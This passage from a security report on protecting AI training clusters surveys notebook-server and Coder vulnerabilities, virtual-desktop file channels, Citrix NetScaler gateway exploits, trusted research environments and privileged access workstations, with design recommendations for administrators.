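Several recent flaws let notebook files get past these protections without requiring malware on the laptop. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44727* (2026) describes one in the feature that converts notebooks to web pages. The feature displayed saved HTML without isolating it, so a script in an output could read cookies and run code on the kernel. OSV's *GHSA-rch3-82jr-f9w9* describes another, which let a notebook display a convincing fake control that gave the attacker the user's token when clicked. In Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73415* (2026), the malicious file was an image that the victim opened in a new browser tab.

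CIRCL's *CVE-2026-40934 (GCVE-0-2026-40934)* (2026) describes another flaw, which let stolen Jupyter Server cookies keep working after the user changed the password and restarted the server. This happened because Jupyter Server never replaced the secret it used to sign cookies. The flaw affected servers that use password sign-in.

Users could also reach each other's files on some shared servers. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-35397 (GCVE-0-2026-35397)* (2026) describes a flaw that let a user read, change and delete files in neighboring folders whose names began with the user's own folder name. In the example from The Mail Archive's *Source*, a user with the folder "user1" could open the folders of user10 to user19. Separate operating system accounts with strict file permissions should contain this flaw, because a server can open only the files its own account can open.

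A malicious website could submit some of JupyterHub's own forms on behalf of a signed-in visitor. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40864* (2026), an attacker could start the visitor's server this way but not get into it. JupyterHub (2026) released the fix a week before it published the details, giving operators time to update, but the fix caused another problem that required a follow-up release. The Auth0 sign-in add-on had a potentially more serious flaw. According to *Auth Bypass in JupyterHub Auth0Authenticator via Unverified Email Claims*, versions up to 17.3.1 relied on unverified email addresses.

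code-server had a flaw that needed only one click. Its built-in proxy, meant for viewing web pages that run in the workspace, also accepted an attacker's address and sent the session cookie there. The attacker could then control the machine with the rights of the user running code-server, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-47269* (2025).

The worst flaw for a company with many workspaces was probably in the Coder platform. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a new workspace can prove its identity to Coder with a signed document. Coder checked that the certificate in the document came from Microsoft but not that the signature was valid, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-46354* (2026). Without an account or access to the owner's laptop, security key or browser, an attacker could forge a document that named someone else's machine and receive its token. vuln.today's *Coder CVE-2026-46354* lists what the token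 gave access to, including the owner's SSH key for Git, GitHub access tokens and other secrets stored for the workspace.

Two other Coder flaws weakened the isolation between workspaces. Coder can start workspaces in advance so that developers don't have to wait, and a system account owns each one until a developer claims it. VulDB's *Coder up to 2.24.3/2.25.1 session expiration* explains that the system account's token stayed valid after the claim, so a workspace that had saved the token could expose other workspaces. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) describes a later flaw that let one workspace access files in another.

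| Flaw | Affected versions | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44727 | Jupyter Server before 2.20.0 | A notebook that the victim opens as a converted web page |
| CVE-2026-40171 (fake control) | Jupyter Notebook before 7.5.6; JupyterLab before 4.5.7 | A notebook file and one click |
| CVE-2026-73415 | JupyterLab before 4.5.10, and 4.6 before 4.6.2 | An image that the victim opens in a new tab |
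| CVE-2026-40934 | Jupyter Server before 2.18.0 | A copied cookie |
| CVE-2026-35397 | Jupyter Server before 2.18.0 | An account with a similarly named folder |
| CVE-2026-40864 | JupyterHub 4.1.0 to 5.4.4 | A signed-in user who visits a malicious site |
| CVE-2025-47269 | code-server before 4.99.4 | One click on a link |
| CVE-2025-58437 (prebuilt workspaces) | Coder 2.22.0 to 2.24.3, 2.25.0 and 2.25.1 | A workspace that saved the old token |
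| CVE-2026-46354 | Coder version 2 before the fixes, which range from 2.24.5 on the oldest patched release line to 2.33.3 on the newest | A connection to the Coder server and the target machine's identifier |
| GO-2026-5923 (file access between workspaces) | Coder from 2.27.0; fixed in 2.29.19, 2.32.9, 2.33.10 and 2.34.4 | Probably control of one workspace |

The advisories describe what attackers could do, but none reports a theft from a training cluster. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the cookie flaw in Jupyter Server and the link flaw in code-server within days of publication, and recorded no known exploitation of either at that time.

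Most of the Jupyter flaws are in Jupyter Server and JupyterLab, which are part of each researcher's environment, so updating JupyterHub does not fix them. Administrators have to rebuild the image that the spawner uses and restart the running servers. Between May and August 2026, they needed to do this at least three times to apply the fixes for the flaws in the table.

### What a compromised laptop yields

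With either design, the laptop doesn't need to store a private key or source code. Someone who steals it while it is locked and encrypted gets almost nothing. An infostealer has no SSH key to copy, but it can still take the browser's cookies.

A copied JupyterHub cookie may be worse than a copied SSH certificate. With default settings, the cookie can work for up to two weeks, and it gives the thief a shell through the notebook kernel. An identity-aware proxy in front of JupyterHub reduces this risk because the thief also has to pass the proxy's checks. The proxy's cookie needs to be bound to the user's device, since a thief could otherwise copy and use both cookies.

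Malware on the researcher's computer can work through the browser without copying the cookie. For example, a malicious browser extension with permission to read and change the notebook site can see the code and results and send its own commands to the kernel. Neither device binding nor an allowlist of programs stops such an extension. Companies can limit managed browsers to approved extensions, or require a separate browser profile with no extensions for cluster work.

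The download button puts files on the laptop, where malware can read them later. Malware with access to the session can also request files without a click from the researcher. An egress limit is then the main obstacle to stealing large files.

Browser-based tools protect a developer's computer from a compromised server better than Remote-SSH does. Calif's attack from such a server relied on the desktop editor's ability to open a local terminal. A web page cannot open one, and the browser's sandbox limits what a hostile server can do.

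Desktop applications that display notebooks can lose this advantage. The security company Sonar found flaws in JupyterLab Desktop that let an attacker run code on the user's computer if the user connected to a malicious Jupyter server or clicked a link in a malicious notebook. Sonar's *More than just data* also describes a flaw in JetBrains' Jupyter plugin that a malicious website could exploit while a notebook was open. Researchers who connect to a server that may be compromised should use an ordinary browser.

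### Settings to check

Idle shutdown deserves attention first because it saves money and reduces risk. A kernel keeps its accelerators and the data in their memory after the researcher closes the tab. If someone forgets a notebook on a four-GPU node from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, it occupies 252 GPU-hours. A one-hour idle limit would cut that to four and leave an intruder fewer running sessions to take over.

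JupyterHub has an optional service that stops inactive servers. Jupyter Server can also stop individual idle kernels, but this is off by default. When turned on, it still leaves kernels running while a browser tab is connected, unless administrators change another setting. A long computation that prints nothing may look idle, so administrators should test the idle limit on one. Either kind of shutdown erases the variables in memory, so researchers need to save anything that took hours to compute.

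Administrators could also cut JupyterHub's cookie lifetime from 14 days to 12 hours, so that a copied cookie would work for at most one working day. This would barely disrupt researchers, because the kernel keeps running when the cookie expires. At worst, they would have to reload the page and sign in again.

Separate web domains alone don't isolate users from each other on the network. JupyterHub doesn't encrypt traffic between its own components by default. Even with that encryption on, users on the same machine may be able to listen to another person's kernel, though not send it commands. Administrators can prevent this by making kernels communicate through Unix sockets. Firewalls should also stop one researcher's server from connecting to another's. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a set of requirements for companies that rent out AI clusters, calls for encryption and mutual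 authentication on all network traffic, and for no public internet access by default.

Download rules mainly guard against accidents and casual copying. Vertex AI Workbench, for example, can disable downloads in JupyterLab, but a researcher, or malware in the session, can still print a file as text in an output cell and copy it from the page. Controlling small files requires a stricter design, such as a virtual desktop with a review of everything that leaves.

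An assessor can test whether a notebook's role is narrow enough by opening a notebook and trying to list another project's storage, read a secret and start a job under a different role. All three attempts should fail. The test takes a few minutes and may reveal permissions that aren't in the written policy.

### Secrets and hidden state in notebook files

Notebooks save their outputs, which can include secrets. A researcher debugging a program might print its settings, including a storage password. Saving the notebook writes the password to the file, and committing the file to Git exposes it to everyone who can read the repository. Clearing the cell later doesn't remove the password from Git's history. Saved outputs can also leak samples of confidential training data.

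Teams can install a tool that strips outputs before each commit, and scan repositories for anything that looks like a key. If a key has already reached the repository, the only reliable remedy is to replace the key. The drawback of stripping outputs is that colleagues must rerun the notebook to see the plots.

Another problem is hidden state. The kernel keeps the effects of every cell it has run, including cells the researcher has since changed or deleted. Suppose one cell loads 10,000 test questions and another removes the ones the model got wrong. If the researcher deletes the second cell, the shortened list remains in memory. The next cell then computes an accuracy that is far too high, and nothing in the file explains why. Jupyter numbers cells in the order they ran, so a gap in the numbers may indicate a missing step, but not what the step did.

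A reviewer who reads such a notebook from top to bottom may approve code that never produced the reported results. An intruder can also redefine a function in the running kernel, which changes later results without altering the file. For code that will run near protected weights, reviewers should ask for a script or a notebook that runs from start to finish in a new kernel, and compare its results with those the researcher reported. Running it as a batch job also frees the accelerators when the job ends.

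## Virtual desktops

A virtual desktop sends the laptop a picture of the screen, while the editor, terminal, browser and SSH keys stay on a server near the cluster. A hosted notebook instead sends text and files to the laptop, where the researcher or malware can save them. With the right settings, a virtual desktop can keep almost all large files from leaving the server, but anything short enough to read on a screen can still get out.

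### How a session works

The researcher opens a viewer program or an equivalent web page on the laptop and connects to a gateway, which accepts connections from outside. The gateway sends the researcher to the company's sign-in service and then issues a session token. A second program, the broker, looks up which desktops the researcher may use. It assigns one or starts a new one from a template, and typically gives the viewer a short-lived ticket for that machine. The gateway then relays traffic between the viewer and the desktop.

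The desktop machine is usually an ordinary virtual machine without accelerators. Researchers use it much like a laptop, for example by opening VS Code there and connecting to a login node with Remote-SSH. The attacks on Remote-SSH still work, but they reach the virtual desktop instead of the researcher's laptop. If a malicious extension on the login node opens a "local" terminal, that terminal runs on the virtual desktop, which holds no email or personal files if the company reserves it for cluster work.

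A display protocol carries the screen image from the server to the viewer. Common protocols are Microsoft's RDP, Citrix's ICA and PCoIP. Software on the server finds the parts of the screen that have changed, compresses them and sends them. A typed letter appears only after the keystroke has reached the server and the new image has come back, so researchers far from the server notice a delay.

### Channels that carry files

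Display protocols can also connect the laptop's clipboard, drives and devices to the remote desktop, a feature called redirection. This makes the desktop more convenient, but it also allows files to travel over a connection meant for screen images.

Clipboard redirection lets researchers copy text or whole files on one machine and paste them on the other. In RDP, the machine where someone copies sends a list of the available data formats, and the other machine requests the data when someone pastes. A program can make the same request without anyone pasting, so a compromised desktop can read a password that the researcher has just copied from a password manager on the laptop.

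Drive redirection shows a laptop folder on the virtual desktop as if it were a network drive. It is a fast way to copy files out, but if the redirected folder includes the laptop's startup folder, a compromised desktop can put malware there.

| Channel | What it can carry | What closing it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Clipboard, desktop to laptop | Text, images and often whole files | Pasting an error message or a figure into a chat or document |
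| Clipboard, laptop to desktop | The same, inward | Pasting commands, code snippets and passwords |
| Drives | Any file, in both directions | Moving papers, slides and small datasets |
| Printers | Documents, which the laptop can save as PDF files | Printing on a printer near the researcher |
| USB devices | Anything on a memory stick | Headsets, drawing tablets and some security keys |
| Sound and camera | Audio and video, including data encoded as sound | Video calls on the desktop; listening to a speech model's output |

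Drives, printers and memory sticks are the easiest to block, because one reviewed route for files can replace all of them. Blocking the clipboard is more disruptive, since researchers paste commands and error messages all day. Many products let administrators allow text to be pasted into the session but not copied out, which keeps about half of the convenience. An attacker could paste in tools, but malware that can type into the session could enter them without the clipboard. At 100 characters a second, a 60-kilobyte script would take ten minutes.

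Disabling USB redirection may stop a security key from working on the virtual desktop, for example when a researcher signs in to an internal website. Some products have a separate channel that forwards only the key's sign-in messages. Administrators should leave that channel open, because otherwise researchers would have to use a weaker sign-in method.

The server has to enforce these settings, since malware on the laptop can change any setting in the viewer. Administrators also need to restrict the virtual desktop's internet access. If its browser can reach a file-sharing site, a researcher or an intruder can upload a checkpoint there without using redirection.

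### What a compromised laptop still gives away

Even if an organization closes all these channels and cuts the desktop off from the internet, malware on the laptop can still record the screen, read keystrokes and type into the open session.

Recording the screen captures whatever the researcher looks at, including code, training settings and loss curves, and text recognition can turn the images back into text. Copying a large model this way would take months, but a training recipe fits in one image. Some viewers use a feature of the laptop's operating system that leaves their window out of screenshots. This stops simple malware, but not an attacker who controls the operating system or someone who photographs the screen with a phone. Arenas, Atkins and colleagues (2019) describe a virtual desktop system from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, in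 *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, and accept that complete protection against scripted screen capture is impossible.

Malware can type commands into the desktop's terminal to do anything the researcher can do there, such as submit a job, change training code or add an SSH key to the researcher's cluster account. This is easier to notice than the same attack over SSH, where malware can open a second session that the researcher never sees. On a virtual desktop the commands appear on the screen, so the intruder has to act quickly or wait until the researcher steps away from the unlocked laptop. The researcher may also notice an intruder who connects from another computer with a stolen token, because many systems disconnect the first viewer when a second one takes over the desktop.

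A typed command can start a program that keeps running on the desktop after the intruder stops typing. If the desktop has no internet access, the program can send data out only through the streamed screen image or through another system the desktop can reach. Rebuilding the desktop from its template after each session removes the program, unless a saved home folder restores it.

### What the design prevents

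Virtual desktops protect well against one-time theft. An infostealer finds no SSH key, source code or training data on the laptop, only the desktop's session token and perhaps a saved password. The laptop may also hold a few traces of the session. For example, Microsoft's viewer for Windows can store pieces of the screen on disk to redraw them faster, and someone who takes the laptop may be able to reassemble legible fragments. Administrators can turn this storage off.

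The design also makes bulk copying slow, as long as the server blocks the file channels, the desktop can't reach the internet and the laptop has no other route to the cluster. Organizations can easily overlook the last condition. If a few researchers have kept direct SSH access because they found the desktop too slow, malware on their laptops can use that access too. An assessor can check all three conditions in an hour by trying to copy a test file out through each channel, upload it from the desktop's browser and fetch it from the laptop over SSH.

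Arenas and colleagues suggest that SSH could be about as safe as a remote desktop if researchers used managed devices on managed networks and the server blocked common file-copying commands. That seems right for casual copying, but it seems to understate the risk from malware, because a program can print a file as text in a terminal and save it at the full speed of the connection. Screen capture is much slower, and its speed depends on how much text fits on the screen.

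### Attacks on the gateway

Every researcher's session passes through the gateway, which often has to accept connections from the internet. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the gateway can get in without compromising anyone's laptop. The best-documented cases involve Citrix NetScaler, a family of network appliances that many organizations use as a gateway for virtual desktops, VPNs (encrypted connections into a company's network) and web traffic.

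In October 2023, Citrix released a fix for CVE-2023-4966, a flaw known as Citrix Bleed. An attacker could send an affected appliance a malformed request and get back part of its memory, which might contain signed-in users' session tokens. In November, CISA (2023) and partner agencies in the US and Australia warned that several groups were exploiting the flaw, including affiliates of the ransomware gang LockBit. According to their advisory, quoted in The Record, attackers could bypass passwords and multifactor authentication by taking over legitimate sessions. LockBit used the flaw to get into Boeing's parts and distribution business.

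Installing the fix did not end sessions that attackers had already taken over. In *Critical Vulnerabilities in Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2023), Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, told administrators to end every active session after updating. Its commands included separate ones for ICA, RDP and PCoIP sessions, so ending web sessions alone would not have been enough.

Citrix disclosed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-5777, in June 2025. It affected appliances set up as ICA or RDP proxies, which relay virtual desktops, according to Security Affairs' *CitrixBleed 2*. Help Net Security's *Critical Citrix NetScaler bug fixed, upgrade ASAP! (CVE-2025-5777)* reported no sign of attacks when the fix came out. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on July 10, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-5777* (2025). That entry also links to an analysis that dates the first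 attacks to mid-June, so the attacks may have gone on for several weeks before most defenders knew of them.

Citrix published its advisory for a third memory leak, CVE-2026-3055, on March 23, 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability impacting Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026). TechRadar's *Critical Citrix NetScaler flaw gets official patch warning from CISA* dates the first observed attacks to four days later, so a company that updates its gateways once a month would probably have patched too late.

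The flaws of September 2026 were worse. Early in the month, attackers were exploiting one that let them bypass the sign-in, according to CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerability in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026). Another, CVE-2026-88771, let anyone who could reach an appliance in its default configuration run commands on it. *Citrix NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited globally for weeks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers used it before a fix existed and installed webshells, small programs that let them return later through a web address. The Dutch government's cybersecurity center said the flaw gave attackers "full control of the gateway" and direct access to the network behind it.

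The suspected attackers had links to a state and hit dozens of companies and government agencies in Europe and North America, according to *Mass exploitation of Citrix NetScaler* (Jones, 2026). Customers had to check their appliances for intruders before updating, because the update might not clean an infected appliance (Jones, 2026, *Citrix NetScaler exploitation began days before public notification*). About a week after the fix, attackers were using another new flaw against fully updated appliances (Kovacs, 2026, *Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler Zero-Day Hits Appliances Patched Days Earlier*). Citrix fixed ten more critical flaws in November (Arghire, 2026, *Citrix Patches 10 Critical NetScaler Vulnerabilities*).

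None of these reports mentions a training cluster, and many of the victims may have used NetScaler for something other than virtual desktops. NetScaler's popularity also attracts attackers and security researchers, so its long list of flaws doesn't show that a rival product is safer. But AI companies have reason to worry about who attacks it. The security company Tenable, quoted by Zorz, estimates that espionage-style hacking groups accounted for about two-thirds of the attacker activity against NetScaler over seven years, and ransomware groups for the rest.

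A hardware security key doesn't protect a token in the gateway's memory. Binding the token to the laptop could help against a memory leak, but not against someone who controls the gateway. The organization therefore has to limit what the gateway can reach. ASD's ACSC, Australia's cybersecurity agency, states in *Gateways* (2026) that a gateway takes on the highest sensitivity of the networks it connects. By that rule, a gateway in front of a training cluster needs the same protection as the cluster.

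Firewalls should let the gateway connect only to the sign-in service, the broker and the desktop machines, and only on the ports they need. Researchers should have to sign in again, with a touch of the security key, to get from the desktop to the cluster. Hijacking a desktop session is then not enough to open a new connection to the cluster, although connections that are already open remain exposed. The company can also hide the gateway from the internet behind a separate product that first checks for a key in the laptop's security chip, so that an attacker needs a flaw in both that product and the gateway.

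The company should also plan for days without a gateway. Greig (2026) reports in *US, UK warn of exploited Citrix NetScaler zero-day bugs* that several security companies urged customers on a Saturday to switch off their appliances, and that Citrix confirmed the flaws and released fixes the next day. Batch jobs on a cluster would keep running during such an outage, but researchers couldn't see or correct them without another way in. A second route set up during an emergency is likely to be badly protected.

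### Trusted research environments

Organizations that hold medical and other personal records have used locked-down virtual desktops for years. A trusted research environment, also called a data safe haven, lets approved researchers analyze such records on the holder's own servers. Arenas and colleagues list several in the UK. Dementias Platform UK gives researchers a virtual desktop instead of transferring the data to them. NHS Scotland's network of safe havens gives trusted researchers remote access. The UK Data Service's Secure Lab uses Citrix software and prevents downloads.

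The Turing design sorts projects into five tiers. A project's tier depends on both the data and what researchers plan to do with it, because combining two harmless datasets can reveal the identities of the people in them.

| Tier | Typical data | Connection | Software packages | Device and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Public data, or data meant for publication | SSH from the internet, without restrictions | Public package servers | Any device, anywhere |
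| 2 | Confidential data whose disclosure would do little harm | Remote desktop from the institution's network | Internal copy of everything, up to six weeks behind | Any device on that network |
| 3 | Personal data and sensitive commercial data | Remote desktop from a restricted network | Internal copy of approved packages | Managed device in a room with controlled entry |
| 4 | Data that could endanger people, or that states and organized criminals are likely to target | As in Tier 3 | As in Tier 3 | Managed device in a high-security room without phones |

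At Tier 2 and above, the server blocks disk, clipboard and device sharing, and the environment has no internet access. Researchers can reach the Tier 2 network through a VPN, but nobody can join the restricted network remotely.

A company that gives its researchers a locked-down virtual desktop on their everyday laptops has built roughly a Tier 2 environment. Arenas and colleagues expect the main risk at Tier 2 to be honest researchers making mistakes or taking shortcuts. From Tier 3 up, they consider outside attackers a significant risk and add managed devices and controlled rooms. Valuable model weights would belong in Tier 4. The Turing design is therefore good evidence that virtual desktops suit sensitive research, but it does not rely on them alone to stop an intruder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise warns, in *Security Architecture Anti-patterns*, against administering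 a system from a less trusted device.

Arenas and colleagues use the term "workaround breach" for cases where a well-meaning researcher finds the rules tiresome and bypasses them, for example by copying a dataset to a personal computer. Technically skilled people can do this easily, and the risk grows when an organization puts data in a higher security tier than necessary. Strict rules can also discourage researchers from joining a project. Arenas and colleagues therefore want a secure environment to be pleasant enough that researchers choose to use it.

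They present this as an assumption about their users, without a survey or measured delays to support it. It still seems likely to hold at an AI company, where researchers are at least as skilled and under more pressure to work fast. A company can look for signs of it by counting requests for exceptions and checking whether confidential code turns up on laptops.

### Bringing packages in

A desktop without internet access needs another way to get software, so the Turing environments keep mirrors, which are internal copies of public package collections. The Tier 2 mirror holds every package but may be up to six weeks behind, though urgent security fixes arrive sooner. The delay works like a minimum package age on a laptop. Arenas and colleagues warn against long delays because researchers often want new packages early.

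The Tier 3 mirror holds only approved packages. Arenas and colleagues recommend basing approval on facts that are easy to check, such as how many people develop and use a package, how often it is updated and whether its source code is available. The TanStack libraries would probably have passed these checks, so the approved list needs a delay as well.

Software that isn't in a mirror, such as a researcher's own code, comes in through a separate storage area to which the researcher gets temporary write-only access. After the upload, the system removes that access and a reviewer checks the files to the standard of the tier. Researchers can then read the files inside the environment but not change them. If installation needs administrator rights, a staff member installs the software.

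Datasets are transferred in a similar way. The provider uploads the data with a token that expires, then checks that the hash of the uploaded file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) matches the hash of the original, which confirms that nothing changed in transit.

### Letting results out

In the Turing design, researchers put the results they want to export in an output folder with the script that produced them. The project lead and a representative of the data's owner then each decide how sensitive the results are. From Tier 2 up, an independent referee does the same. The referee can read the script and ask questions, and may not need to see the original data. The results can be published only if everyone agrees they belong in Tier 0 or 1. If the owner approved a type of result in advance, such as a summary table, the project lead and a referee can release it without asking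 the owner again.

The referees are unpaid volunteers from other projects, and program managers step in when none is available. An AI company would need a faster process. If 100 researchers each export five plots a day and each check takes three minutes, checking takes 25 hours of staff time a day. Arenas and colleagues reduce the number of exports by putting tools such as GitLab and a shared document editor inside the environment. Researchers can then write most of a paper there and export only the finished text and figures.

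Reviewers also can't judge every kind of file. Arenas and colleagues call the question of whether a trained neural network reveals its training data "very subtle" and recommend expert review. In 2019, they knew of no guidelines for checking the outputs of complex machine learning methods. Even in a plot, a determined attacker could hide data. A 500-kilobyte image has room for a two-page training recipe, stored as color changes too small for a reviewer to see. Human checks are therefore better at catching mistakes than deliberate theft.

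The NCSC published new guidance in May 2026 for organizations that expect targeted attacks by people who can find and combine unknown flaws. In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), the NCSC says that a single appliance between two networks cannot eliminate the risk. It advises organizations to work out which data has to move and then design the whole route. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the route as a pipeline of steps that each add confidence in the data. The NCSC is also retiring its older designs for importing and exporting data, so companies that followed them should expect to revise their systems.

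For a plot, such a pipeline could convert the file to a plain image, redraw it at a lower resolution on a separate machine, check its size and log the release. Redrawing destroys many hidden messages, but not all. A daily limit for each researcher then caps how much an attacker can hide, and staff can spend their time on larger or unusual files. Checkpoints need a different rule, because no filter can show whether one is safe to release. They should stay inside unless two people approve the transfer and know where the file is going.

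## Privileged access workstations

When a researcher opens a virtual desktop from an everyday laptop, the laptop shows the screen and sends the keystrokes, so malware on it can still control the session. A privileged access workstation (PAW) is a locked-down device that replaces the laptop for sensitive work and isn't used for email or general browsing. If the cluster accepts sessions only from PAWs, malware on an everyday laptop has no session to hijack. But security agencies wrote their PAW guidance for system administrators, and researchers need more software and web access than most administrators do.

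### The browse-down rule

PAWs follow a rule called browse-down, which means that people may administer a system only from a device they trust at least as much as the system. Browse-up, which means administering a system from a less trusted device, comes first in the NCSC's list of common designs to avoid.

Everything a researcher sees and types in a remote session passes through the operating system of the device in front of them. Whoever controls that device can insert their own commands, which the server receives over an authenticated connection. Strengthening the server doesn't help, because it is correctly running commands that appear to come from an authorized user.

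Many organizations put a bastion between an administrator's device and the systems it manages, and expect the bastion to make up for a device they can't trust. The NCSC calls this a misconception. A bastion can record what administrators do and reduce the number of exposed protocols, but it can't show that the right person is typing. Two-factor sign-in can't show this either, since malware can take over the session afterward. The bastion is also a target. An attacker who controls such an intermediary may gain network access to most of a company's systems, according to Microsoft's *Privileged access*.

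The NCSC treats any device that browses the web or reads external email as untrusted. By that test, a researcher who opens a virtual desktop from an everyday laptop is "browsing up", or reaching a more trusted system from a less trusted device. ETSI, a European standards body, also rules out ordinary company laptops, even hardened ones, because employees need too many programs on them. This guidance strictly concerns administration, which most researchers don't do, but its reasoning still applies to them because malware can copy a weight file the researcher can read without needing administrator rights.

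Reversing the two machines still satisfies the rule. The researcher works on a clean device and reads email in a remote desktop or virtual machine displayed on it. If a malicious attachment takes over the email desktop, the malware controls what appears in that window and receives whatever the researcher types there, but it does not control the clean device or the cluster session in the next window.

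Malware in the email desktop could still get around the separation by exploiting a flaw in the viewer, reading a shared clipboard or drawing a fake sign-in box in its own window. The company should turn off clipboard sharing and use a hardware key for the cluster, so that a password typed into the wrong window isn't enough to sign in.

### What the NCSC and ETSI require

The NCSC announced a set of principles for PAWs on March 24, 2025, according to Cyber Tzar's *Privileged access workstations* (2025). ETSI cites these principles for the browse-down rule and gives detailed requirements in a three-part specification, TS 103 994. Part 1 (ETSI, 2024) covers the device, and Part 2 (July 2025) covers its connections. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Privileged Access Workstations; Part 3* (2026) explains how to fit the devices into an organization. ETSI wrote the series for telecoms companies first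 but intends it for any industry.

| Area | Main requirements and recommendations | What they hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A new physical device from a trusted supplier, with a security chip, secure boot and an encrypted disk | Tampering before delivery, theft, and malware that loads before the operating system |
| Software | Only approved programs; no email or messaging; critical updates within 14 days | Phishing and most malware |
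| Accounts | Credentials separate from the company's ordinary sign-in; a hardware-based second factor; no administrator rights in daily use | Use of a stolen company account |
| Network | No direct internet access by default; no programs that accept incoming connections | Malicious websites, attacks from the local network and contact with an attacker's server |
| Files | Memory sticks blocked by default; a checked route for imports and exports | Malware carried in and data carried out |
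| Monitoring | Logs sent out almost immediately; an alert for every configuration change | Quiet weakening of the device |

The separate credentials help against attacks like Hacktron's on OpenAI's single sign-on. A cluster that accepts only a separate PAW account would have rejected the tokens from that attack.

ETSI forbids PAWs from connecting to the sign-in pages that hotels and airports often require for Wi-Fi, because the device would have to connect to an unknown machine without its usual protection. A traveling researcher can use a hotspot on a company phone instead. The PAW encrypts all its traffic and accepts no incoming connections, so someone who compromised the phone would have little to attack.

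ETSI also requires staff to manage PAWs only from other PAWs. Otherwise, an attacker who compromised an administrator's everyday laptop could change the list of approved programs and then install malware on every PAW in the company.

ETSI warns that a PAW used on both an isolated system and other networks becomes a bridge between them, even if it never connects to both at once, because it can store malicious data and pass it on later. The SL5 draft forbids network links between weight enclaves, and carrying a workstation from one enclave to another would partly defeat that ban.

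ETSI also warns that a PAW may have to connect to less trustworthy systems, and recommends extra separation, such as a jump host, if the risk is too high. A cluster where researchers run packages from the internet is one such system. A malicious package on the cluster could use a VS Code Remote-SSH connection to reach the PAW, so a plain terminal or a virtual desktop viewer is a better choice.

Companies also need a plan for when the PAWs don't work. ETSI describes "break-glass" accounts, which bypass the usual technical controls in an emergency. Any use of one should trigger an immediate alert and a full investigation, and the company should test the accounts regularly. Without such a plan, staff are likely to use ordinary laptops instead, perhaps during an attack.

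PAWs offer little protection against a dishonest employee, because they are designed on the assumption that the signed-in user is trustworthy. ETSI says PAWs are still needed in a zero trust network, which checks every request instead of trusting anything inside the company.

### Microsoft's own program

Microsoft has run one of the largest PAW programs, under the name secure admin workstations. Microsoft reports that a dedicated team supports more than 40,000 administrators. Each administrator has one laptop with separate environments for administration and for ordinary work such as email, documents and browsing. The laptop's host system runs only signed or approved programs and can open only a restricted set of websites.

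Administrators can't download scripts, code modules or other software themselves. Microsoft's engineers review and sign everything that runs on the workstation. An early difficulty was finding out which tools administrators already used, so that someone could review them. A research team's list of tools would be much longer and would change every week.

Once a team joins Microsoft's PAW program, its members can use their administrator privileges only from a PAW. The privileges normally last four to eight hours. To test whether a company enforces the use of its PAWs, an assessor can try to sign in from an everyday laptop with valid credentials, which should fail.

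To protect the supply chain, the company builds these workstations on a dedicated production line and tracks each one from the factory to its user. It builds each device for a particular person instead of drawing on stock, which has made the program harder to expand worldwide. New users borrow a workstation while they wait for theirs.

An older account, Microsoft's *Protecting high-risk environments with secure admin workstations*, now archived, reported about 35,000 devices, of which only 30 to 40 connected to the company's most sensitive environments. People with that access had a second laptop for everyday work. Microsoft called this a "relatively high-cost solution" and said users needed time to adjust to the limits. Users also asked for extra software, and the company sometimes preinstalled a tool so that it would run without administrator rights.

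These figures show that a large company can run PAWs for tens of thousands of technical staff. They measure the program's size, not how many attacks it stopped, and they come from a company that sells the software involved. They also cover administrators, whose work depends much less on trying new code than researchers' work does.

### Three ways to build one

The simplest PAW is a second laptop. The researcher uses it only for the cluster and keeps an ordinary laptop for email, papers and chat. The two share no hardware, so malware on one can reach the other only through a network or something the researcher carries across. The drawback is that to search the web for an error message from the cluster, the researcher has to get it onto the ordinary laptop by retyping it, photographing it or sending it through the export route.

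The second laptop isn't very expensive. If it costs $2,000 and lasts four years, equipping 500 researchers costs $250,000 a year. Reviewing software, handling exports and supporting the devices probably cost more, because they need staff.

A split machine does the same job with one laptop, using a hypervisor, a program that runs several virtual machines on one computer, to keep sensitive work apart from everything else. Microsoft's workstations use this build, and the NCSC accepts a virtual machine on the clean device as a way to browse down. Email and the web have to run in the virtual machine, on top of a locked-down host. If a company instead installs a "secure" virtual machine on an everyday laptop, malware on the laptop runs underneath the virtual machine and can control it.

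Malware could still escape from the everyday side through a flaw in the hypervisor, or through shared features such as the clipboard and USB devices. The researcher has only one machine to carry, but video calls and other demanding programs may run slowly in the virtual machine. The company needs engineers who can maintain the split, since a mistake in one setting could connect the two sides.

A thin client stores almost nothing. It starts a small read-only system and opens a viewer or a browser, while the researcher's tools run on a virtual desktop near the cluster. Becrypt sells a browser-based device of this kind, developed with the NCSC, and describes it as widely deployed across the UK government and critical infrastructure (Becrypt, 2023). This is the vendor's own description, so it is better evidence that such devices exist than that they withstand attack.

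Someone who steals a thin client while it is switched off gets very little, and restarting the device removes most malware. During a session, though, the browser holds a working session token that a browser flaw could expose. The device also depends completely on the virtual desktop's gateway, so it doesn't protect against gateway flaws like those in Citrix NetScaler. It must also stay off the general web, because opening both the cluster and arbitrary websites in one browser exposes it to much the same attacks as an everyday laptop.

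| Build | Remaining exposure | Cost | Nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second laptop | Files moved between the machines; attacks from the cluster; theft or tampering | An extra device for each person, plus support | Two machines to carry; no easy copying between them |
| One machine split by a hypervisor | All of these, plus escape from the everyday side and mistakes in the split | One better laptop, plus specialist engineers | One machine, but slower everyday programs |
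| Thin client | The live session; browser or viewer flaws; the gateway and the desktop server | A cheap device, plus a virtual desktop for each user | Display delay; useless without a network |

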